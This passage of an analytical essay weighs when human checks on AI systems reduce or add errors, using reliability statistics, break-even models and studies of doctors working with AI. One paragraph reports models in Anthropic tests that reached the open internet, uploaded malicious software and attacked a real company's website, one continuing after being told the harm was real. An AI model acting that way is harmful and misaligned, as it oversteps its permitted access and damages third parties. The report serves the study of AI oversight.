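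Separately written programs can also share flaws, which makes their combined reliability harder to know. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output once a second. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together, and the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others.

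A hospital that replaced the approving doctor with a second AI system would need to know how often the two systems are wrong about the same patient. It couldn't calculate this by multiplying their error rates. A doctor may also get the same difficult patients wrong as the first system, but copies of one model share every flaw. If a thousand hospitals use a system that misreads the signs of a particular poisoning, it will misread them in all thousand. A hundred thousand cases without an error wouldn't reveal the flaw if none of those patients had been poisoned.

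The rule also requires somebody to notice failures. A car crash is obvious, but a missed cancer may be discovered a year later or never. In Utah's pilot, the doctors who review the renewals also produce the evidence on whether the system can work without them. Once they review only a random sample, they produce less new evidence, even though failures are supposed to be rarer by then and so take more cases to find.

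### General-purpose AI models in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is very rapid progress in capability, but a model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length, and few people would let a machine with that failure rate work unchecked if its mistakes were serious.

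A simple model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose the AI has the same chance of a ruinous mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

0.5^(*t*/27).

If mistakes arrive at a constant rate, an AI system that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and 99.9% of the time only on tasks of just over two minutes. Real mistakes don't arrive so evenly, and some short tasks are harder than long ones. For 99.9% success on 27-hour tasks, the length of task the system completes half the time would have to grow almost 700-fold, which would take a little under three years at the current pace.

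AI may succeed less often outside benchmarks than on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed at Google.

Measurement also gets harder as models improve, much as Kalra and Paddock found with cars. In March, the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model had completed nearly everything in the test. The pace of improvement is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's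 data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Some researchers now measure reliability separately from capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 tasks in airline customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agents' tools fail. One of their measures is consistency. If an agent completes task *t* in a share *p*ₜ of its runs, its consistency on that task is

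(2*p*ₜ − 1)²,

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Two agents that are each right half the time can need different amounts of human help. One might always complete the same half of its tasks and always fail at the rest, which gives it a consistency of 1. The other might have an even chance of success on every task, which gives it a consistency of 0. A manager can give people the tasks that the consistent agent fails at and let it do the others unsupervised, but someone has to check everything the inconsistent agent does.

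Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded. On the general tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, which matters if a machine is supposed to call a person when it is unsure.

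Recent models do better on some measures. Their stated confidence matches their average success rate more closely, and they break rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, much less often. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases if the agent behaved well in the other 99%. Their tests are also too small to provide much evidence about harm that rare. With five runs of 26 tasks, an agent could have no severe violations in 130 trials and still have a true rate of 2.3%, even if repeated runs of the same task counted as independent.

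Developers have found rare failures by searching for them on a huge scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for tests in which a model had reached the open internet. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models. One uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built the tests in all the cases.

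The failures had a common cause and recurred where it was present, so dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a meaningful failure rate. The false information about the simulation doesn't fully explain the failures. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

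### Acting on what the evidence supports

Error correction may thus stop being a good reason to involve people some time before anyone can show that it has. Suppose the diagnostic system's true rate of dangerous errors falls to one in 100,000 this year, and that at this rate the doctor's approval does more harm than good. The hospital would need about 300,000 cases without a dangerous error to show that the rate is this low. After 30,000 such cases, it still couldn't rule out a rate of one in 10,000, so someone who cares only about results would still have reason to keep the doctor. In the earlier notation, the hospital has to judge *B*(*r*) and *c*(*r*) by the reliability it can demonstrate, because it doesn't know the true value of *r*.

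Waiting for 95% confidence is not always right, because delay also harms people if the machine really is better. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared models of introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers and waiting until they are much safer. It found that introducing them earlier could prevent more harm. A careful instrumentalist would weigh how much harm would result if removing people proved to be a mistake, and how easily they could be brought back. A hospital can easily restore doctors' review of prescriptions after a month of bad results, but restoring human control after an automated system has caused a nuclear accident would be too late.

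Unproven reliability does not always require a person, either. Littlewood and Strigini report that, under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it might be. When a system had to be more reliable than that, designers added separate safety mechanisms, which can be other machines. A person is only one possible safeguard, and using one makes sense only if they are better or cheaper than the others.

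One objection is that nobody asks this much of people. A teenager can drive alone after a short road test. RAND observed that such a test could show that a driverless car has basic driving skills but not how safe it is, and the same is true of the teenager. Surgeons don't have to complete 3,000 operations without a serious error before they can work unsupervised. Littlewood and Strigini themselves noted that surgery by humans is "quite failure-prone", so even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. If doctors make a dangerous error with one patient in 500, 3,000 cases without such an error are enough to show that a machine does better on similar patients, and demanding a million more would protect nobody.

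Some differences between machines and people are reasons to want more evidence about a machine, but they don't justify requiring it to fail less often than the people it would replace. A teenage driver comes from a population that drives about three trillion miles a year in the United States, so insurers know roughly what to expect, whereas a new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways that nobody has measured. Unlike people, copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same time, and one update can change them all overnight.

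People who disagree about how much proof is enough may also be disagreeing about values. Someone who wants human doctors regardless of results can always ask for another 100,000 cases, and for the rarest failures that request will sound reasonable for decades. A person who cares only about results should be able to say in advance how many cases, and what error rate, would lead them to accept the machine without a doctor.

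## When a human check corrects more errors than it adds

A person reviewing a machine's output can correct its errors but can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Suppose a system reads head scans and reports either bleeding or no bleeding, and a radiologist reviews every report. Let *e* be the machine's error rate. Let *c* now stand for the share of its errors the radiologist corrects, and *f* for the share of its correct reports the radiologist overrides.

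With only two possible answers, changing a wrong report always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Review therefore removes an error in *e*·*c* of all cases and adds one in (1 − *e*)·*f*. It reduces the number of errors only if

*e*·*c* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Suppose the radiologist corrects half of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.5) and overrides 2% of its correct reports (*f* = 0.02). For every 10,000 scans, the results are:

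| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 180 | 320 fewer errors |
| About 3.8% | 192 | 192 | None |
| 1% | 50 | 198 | 148 more errors |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 195 more errors |

Review improves accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the machine's error rate is 10%, but lowers it by about 1.5 points when the error rate is 1%. The break-even error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 3.8%. The radiologist's skill is the same in every row, but a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct reports that the radiologist might wrongly change. Even a radiologist who caught every error would lower accuracy once the machine's error rate fell below about 2%.

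A hospital can sometimes tell that review is doing harm without knowing which changes were right. If radiologists change 2% of an AI system's reports and the system is wrong in 0.5% of them, at least three-quarters of the changes must be mistakes.

Suppose an error that stays in the report does *k* times as much harm as a false override. The break-even error rate is then *f*/(*kc* + *f*), which for *k* = 10 is about 0.4%. Review is therefore worthwhile for a machine with a 1% error rate, even though it increases the number of errors. If *k* is 1,000, review is worthwhile as long as the machine errs in more than about one case in 25,000. A higher *k* lowers the break-even rate, but as long as *c* and *f* stay fixed and *f* is above zero, review does more harm than good once the machine is reliable enough.

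A high value of *k* is realistic only if most false overrides err on the side of caution, such as by ordering an unnecessary second scan. A radiologist who changes a correct report of bleeding to "no bleeding" causes the harm that the review is meant to prevent. A hospital could avoid this by letting radiologists add a warning but not remove one. The calculation also leaves out the radiologist's time, which would raise the threshold, and the rare cases in which the machine gives no report.

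### Broken legs and shared errors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a more general account of when a person and a machine achieve synergy by doing better together than either does alone. They describe each decision by a "reliance pattern" of three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). Four of the eight patterns matter most, because in them the person and the machine disagree:

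| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| 101 | The person rightly overrides the machine |
| 010 | The person wrongly overrides the machine |
| 011 | The person rightly gives way to the machine |
| 100 | The person wrongly gives way to the machine |

"Human correction" holds if the person's answer overrides a wrong answer from the machine with a right one more often than it overrides a right answer with a wrong one. "Algorithmic correction" is the same condition with the roles swapped. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if any answer the person and the machine agree on becomes the final decision, there is synergy (the final decisions are more accurate than either the person or the machine alone) if and only if both kinds of correction hold.

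If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough by itself, because a team that beats the machine then also beats the person. Under agreement, 101 occurs in *e*·*c* of cases and 010 in (1 − *e*)·*f*, so human correction is the same as the break-even condition. The assumed override rate of 2% may also be too low. In one clinical data set that Campagner and colleagues analyse, radiologists corrected 66% of a simulated AI system's errors but overrode 20% of its correct answers, which gives a break-even error rate of about 23%.

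A less accurate person can still correct a more accurate machine if the person knows something that it doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. A radiologist may likewise know about an operation last week that explains an odd shadow on a scan. Synergy under agreement requires such "broken leg" cases, but they are not enough. People also imagine exceptions, and human correction fails if they imagine more exceptions than they find.

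A machine that never receives a piece of information will keep making the errors that come from lacking it, however well it uses everything else. Those errors limit how far *e* can fall, so there is still a reason to involve someone who has the information. But the hospital could give the machine the surgical notes, and then the radiologist would lose the advantage in that case.

Two equally skilled reviewers can be of very different use, depending on whether they make the same mistakes as the machine. Let *e*ₘ and *e*ₕ be the error rates of the machine and the person, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Both are wrong with probability

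*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + *ρ*√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)).

Suppose a person and a machine are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the person is right in 90% of the cases the machine gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the person is right in only 45% of the cases the machine gets wrong. A weaker reviewer, who is wrong in 20% of cases but independently of the machine, would be right in 80% of them. This reviewer would also disagree with more of the machine's correct answers, and so would need good judgment about when to insist. Such judgment doesn't help with errors that the reviewer would have made too.

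Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how much correlation is too much. They consider rules that combine a person's and a machine's answers using only the answers and how confident each is. Above a certain correlation, they argue, no such rule can beat the better of the two. If both have accuracy *a*, their formula for this threshold becomes

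*ρ*\* ≈ *a*²/(1 − *a*).

Guo and colleagues state the formula for accuracies near chance, which is 50% in a yes/no task. There, the threshold for the correlation between partners' errors is about 0.5. They also remark that near-perfect partners need errors with almost no correlation, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Its threshold rises with accuracy and passes 1, the highest possible correlation, at an accuracy of about 62%, so the formula would rule out no pairs more accurate than that. They note that at high accuracy the threshold also depends on how well each partner's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The formula is therefore of little use for assessing human checks on a machine that is right 99% of the time. Their data on labelling images do support the general point about shared errors. Pairs below the estimated threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on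 average, while pairs above it had no statistically significant gain.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

The claim that checking eventually does harm assumes that people's skill at checking stays the same while machines improve. The break-even condition can also be written as

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

When the machine's error rate is 10%, a reviewer corrects more errors than they add only if the share of errors they correct is more than 9 times the share of correct outputs they spoil. This ratio must exceed 99 at an error rate of 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. The radiologist in the example has a ratio of 25, which is high enough at 10% but not at 1%.

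A radiologist who noticed that the machine had improved might override it less often. If *f* fell to 0.2% while *c* stayed at 0.5, the ratio would be 250, and review would help again at an error rate of 1%. But someone who overrides less often will usually catch fewer errors too. If both shares fall by the same factor, the ratio doesn't change, so the radiologist has to get better at telling wrong reports from right ones.

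*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an ideal reviewer and a fallible one, who each combine their own evidence with a machine's estimate of some quantity. The ideal reviewer knows how much of the evidence overlaps and weights everything correctly, so they never make the result worse, however good the machine becomes. The fallible reviewer treats the two sources as independent and so counts the shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor might take a blood test as extra support for a diagnosis that the machine had already based on the same test.

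With a fallible reviewer, the machine does better alone once it is good enough, and it reaches that point sooner the more its evidence overlaps with the reviewer's. In an illustrative case from Amin and colleagues, the reviewer's evidence is as precise as what anyone would know beforehand. If the reviewer already has 10% of the machine's evidence, the machine does better alone once its evidence is about 5.7 times as precise as the reviewer's. At 45%, about 1.5 times is enough. Above 75%, the machine does better alone whenever its evidence is more precise than the reviewer's. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. Training, or showing reviewers which parts of the machine's evidence are new to them, could postpone the point at which the machine does better alone.

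Reviewers may instead get worse, because more capable machines take on longer tasks with results that are harder to inspect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews, but *c*, in the notation above, was lower than they thought. They missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have revealed them.

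### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The hospital can have the radiologist review only the scans that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose the system is wrong about 1% of all scans and marks 5% as doubtful, and these include 60% of its errors. The error rate is then 12% among the doubtful scans, well above the break-even rate of 3.8%, and only about 0.4% among the rest. For every 10,000 scans, having the same radiologist review only the doubtful ones reduces the total number of errors by about 21, whereas reviewing every scan increases it by 148.

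Selective review works only if the machine's confidence predicts its errors well. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that people can make better decisions with a less accurate machine if its confidence scores better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, whether or not the machine is right. By the paper's formula, the person could reach about 84% accuracy with a machine that is right 70% of the time and has very informative confidence scores, but only 77% with a machine that is right 75% of the time and has poor ones. But if the person is only guessing, the more accurate machine is always better.

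The same formula can show what happens to selective review as machines improve. Suppose the person is right about 90% of the cases they receive, and that a randomly chosen right answer from the machine has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. If the person makes the best possible use of these scores, the results are:

| Machine's error rate alone | Cases the person decides | Error rate with selective review | Share of errors removed |
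|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3.9% | 61% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.76% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.096% | 4% |

The formula assumes that people step in only when they are more likely than the machine to be right, so selective review does no harm here. But its benefit shrinks faster than the machine's error rate, and at some point the benefit is too small to justify keeping a radiologist available.

The assumption that people are right about 90% of the doubtful cases is also generous, since cases that are hard for machines are often hard for people too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested selective review on 1,586 questions that involved expert knowledge, checking facts, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the questions held back for testing, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters'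 majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of choosing between their answers raised accuracy to 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the model alone.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence predicted poorly which questions these were. For detecting deception, its confidence predicted this no better than chance. Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. This helped people when the model's main answer was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The study was too small to measure a gain of 0.4 points reliably, and the raters were not experts.

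Experts may have more to add. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 expert quiz players compete in teams with AI agents, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. But the AI's stated confidence was nearly useless when it disagreed with the experts, which is when they most needed it. Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

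*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how selective review changes as AI improves. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate *x* of the probability that a statement was true. Relying on the estimate alone would give the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers compared this with how often participants were right at each value of *x* to work out which statements to leave to the AI.

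When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had simply followed it, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the rest. With GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, this policy was significantly more accurate than full automation. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still receive a substantial share of the cases, though much smaller than before, but the gain over full automation would be negligible. The estimate relies on the earlier human results, not a new experiment, and the participants were untrained. Still, it suggests that selective review mostly delays the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. Checking would remain worthwhile for longer where people have information that the machine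 cannot get.

### Machines that check machines

The same break-even condition applies when a second machine does the checking. Suppose one AI system wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if their errors overlap. At 5%, the less accurate system catches none of the other's errors.

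Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using models from different developers reduces the overlap, drawing on 15 models' written answers and signals read from inside them. In one set of tests on the internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the signals. Differences in accuracy mattered more than the small change in correlation.

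Some shared errors are easy to find without knowing the right answer. If two models each accept both that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, both have made a mistake. But Gorbett and colleagues found that checking for such contradictions misses models that are consistently wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

Stronger models may also be worse at catching one another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. This is a reason to want a different kind of checker, possibly a person. But these comparisons between models don't show that people would catch the errors that models share. To find out, a hospital would have to measure how often its radiologists correct reports that a second machine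 has already passed.

Machine checkers can make human review harmful sooner. The radiologist from the first example improves accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points when the system misreads 6% of scans, but lowers it by about one point if a second machine has already reduced the error rate to 2%. The second machine then replaces the radiologist as the checker, unless people easily recognise the remaining errors, in which case *c* is higher and the radiologist is still useful.

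### Tasks with no agreed right answer

To calculate *e*, *c* and *f*, someone must establish which answers were right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers can therefore measure synergy only after the fact. Any gain also counts as synergy, however small it is and however much time and effort it takes. A radiologist who spends an hour on each scan to prevent one error in 10,000 scans could satisfy the definition.

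For some decisions, the right answer never becomes known, because people disagree about what would make an answer right. Suppose a machine recommends that an 85-year-old patient move into a care home, but the doctor thinks she should return to her own house. The care home would be safer, but she would have more freedom in her own house. No later test will show whether the doctor was wrong to override the machine, so there is no break-even error rate. Xu and colleagues mention a similar problem in overseeing AI, where people have to judge whether a model's behaviour fits human values.

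As with Chang's hard choices, greater reliability doesn't remove the need for a person here, but the person needed is the patient, not a checker. If people agreed on a standard, such as how satisfied patients are a year later, the hospital could score the machine and the doctor against it, and the break-even condition would apply again. Some parts of the decision, such as how likely she is to fall on the stairs, already have right answers. A hospital could let a machine make that prediction and let the patient make the choice.

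## How people have fared when working with more accurate machines

Whether a human check corrects more errors than it introduces depends on what people do when they disagree with a machine. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this, but most compare people who have a machine's help with people who don't. Far fewer also measure how the machine does alone, and without that measurement nobody can tell whether the person improves on the machine's results.

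### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a standard unit, Hedges' *g*. Leaving aside a small correction, it is

*g* = (combination's average score − better member's average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

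A positive *g* means synergy, where a person and an AI system do better together than the better of the two would alone. Over 370 results, the average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combinations usually did worse than their better member would have alone. They still beat people working alone, by 0.64. A company that tests its staff with and without an AI system will therefore usually see an improvement, and may not notice that the system would have done better without them.

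The result depended heavily on which member was better. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced an average gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, it produced an average loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
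| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was as accurate at recognising birds as it was at spotting fake reviews, and the experimenters used the same interface and recruited from the same pool of people for both tasks. The people were good at recognising birds but little better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

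If this explanation is right, human involvement will stop improving results in more and more tasks as AI becomes more accurate than people at them. But this prediction is an inference from comparing different tasks. The experiments did not follow one group of people on one task while the machine improved.

The type of task also mattered. Combining people with AI produced an average loss of 0.27 when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, and an average gain of 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, although the 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out a true gain of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often has parts that suit people and parts that suit machines. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person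 made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance.

These averages combine very different results, so they don't predict what would happen in a particular hospital. Comparing a team with its higher-scoring member is also slightly too strict, because that member may have been a little lucky in the experiment.

The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) fills this gap with a review that AI agents update by finding new papers and extracting the results. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Fewer than 9% of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Without eight outlying experiments,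 the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. The loss has persisted since 2023, but the interval overlaps with the one from the earlier experiments, so there is no good evidence that it has grown.

In the newer studies, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

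Combining human and AI work doesn't always improve creative work. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, describes a study in which business professors at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements for beauty products. Advertisements made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19%, while experts' advertisements did worse when AI edited them. But when people learned that AI had made an advertisement, they became almost a third less likely to buy the product. A company might therefore involve a human designer because customers want one, even if the designer doesn't improve the advertisement. The researchers did not test advertisements that AI made and a person edited.

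### Practice and feedback

A radiologist who works with the same AI system for a year may learn which of its reports to doubt, but participants in most of these experiments had no such chance. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study consisted of a single session with 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case.

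Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without this feedback:

| Condition | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern is clearest where the AI explained its answers. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets them find out which explanations to believe. But the intervals are wide, and the last row is based on only 24 results. None of the studies assigned only some of its participants to receive feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason. Berger and colleagues checked several such reasons and found the same pattern, but they describe their findings as "by no means definitive".

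Feedback can reduce the loss in two ways. People may learn to recognise the machine's errors, which could let them do better with the machine than it does alone, or they may learn only that the machine is better and follow it more often, which at most brings them up to its level. Berger and colleagues, who had case-by-case data for three studies, found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

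People also have fewer errors to learn from as the machine improves. Over 30 cases, an AI that is right 73% of the time will make about eight errors. One that is right 99% of the time has only a 26% chance of making any. A hospital could make up for this by collecting the system's past mistakes and training doctors on them. Doctors also have to find out about an error before they can learn from it, which can take years with a missed cancer.

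### Why people overrule a better machine

Campagner and colleagues tested their conditions for synergy on seven studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% |
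| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the doctors with AI did better than either did alone. Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that people come to rely too much on an accurate AI and stop correcting it.

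Their own counts, however, show that most of the loss came from doctors who followed the AI too little. Across those four studies, in the 1,188 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave way only 14% of the time. In the 2,016 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, the doctor ended up with the wrong answer 66% of the time. Having to commit to a diagnosis first may have made doctors more reluctant to change it.

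In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 article by Rieger and colleagues, lists three reasons psychologists have proposed for this reluctance. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and merely approving the machine's answer feels wrong. They underestimate how accurate the machine is, even after seeing the statistics. They also trust advice more if they think it comes from a person. The In-Mind article calls the result *verschlimmbessern*, a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it.

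People may stop underestimating machines as they get used to good ones. Their wish to contribute could last longer, because a doctor who is legally responsible for the final decision has a reason to do more than agree with the machine. In-Mind recommends systems that show people which kinds of case the system handles badly, and that request human input only when a person is likely to do better. It does not conclude that people should leave these decisions to machines.

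Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. They told one group that the system was 100% reliable, another 90% and another 80%, and told the last group nothing about its reliability. Only the first group followed the system consistently. Its members reached a median of 100% correct and took half as long. The other groups were less accurate than the system because they trusted their own judgment more than the system, although their judgment was much worse.

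The groups were small, but the people who did best had stopped checking the system and just followed it. That is a problem for anyone who wants people to check very accurate machines. A hospital could not honestly tell its doctors that a diagnostic system is 100% reliable, and these results suggest that even a 10% chance of error can make people fall back on their own judgment.

### Doctors and lawyers with language models

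Several trials have compared professionals using a large language model, professionals working without one, and the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

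The doctors may have scored badly with the model because they didn't know how to use it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 70 doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The model produced its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's, set out where the two differed and invited discussion. Some doctors saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards.

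Other studies used systems that look up medical literature. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw the answer from the AI system CORA, with its sources, and could change their own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care*, tested their own system, OrthoPilot, on the records of 307 patients with bone and joint conditions. Eighty-one doctors diagnosed the patients and planned their treatment, first on their own and then, at least a month later, with OrthoPilot's answers.

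| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 trial | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Li and colleagues, doctors with 25 years' experience or more | 65.4% | 76.0% | 80.0% |

In all four studies, the AI alone scored highest. Its help improved the doctors' scores in three of them, but in the 2024 trial the difference of two percentage points was not statistically significant. Doctors came much closer to the model's score with Everett and colleagues' collaborative version than with ordinary access in the 2024 trial, although the model alone performed about equally well in both studies. But Everett and colleagues found no sign that doctors using the model did better than the model alone. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and they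 measured the model on only 30 answers, so they could have missed a small gap in either direction.

The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), also describes a problem with asking the AI for a second opinion. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. But in a sample of cases where the doctor had gone first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer is less likely to catch the doctor's errors.

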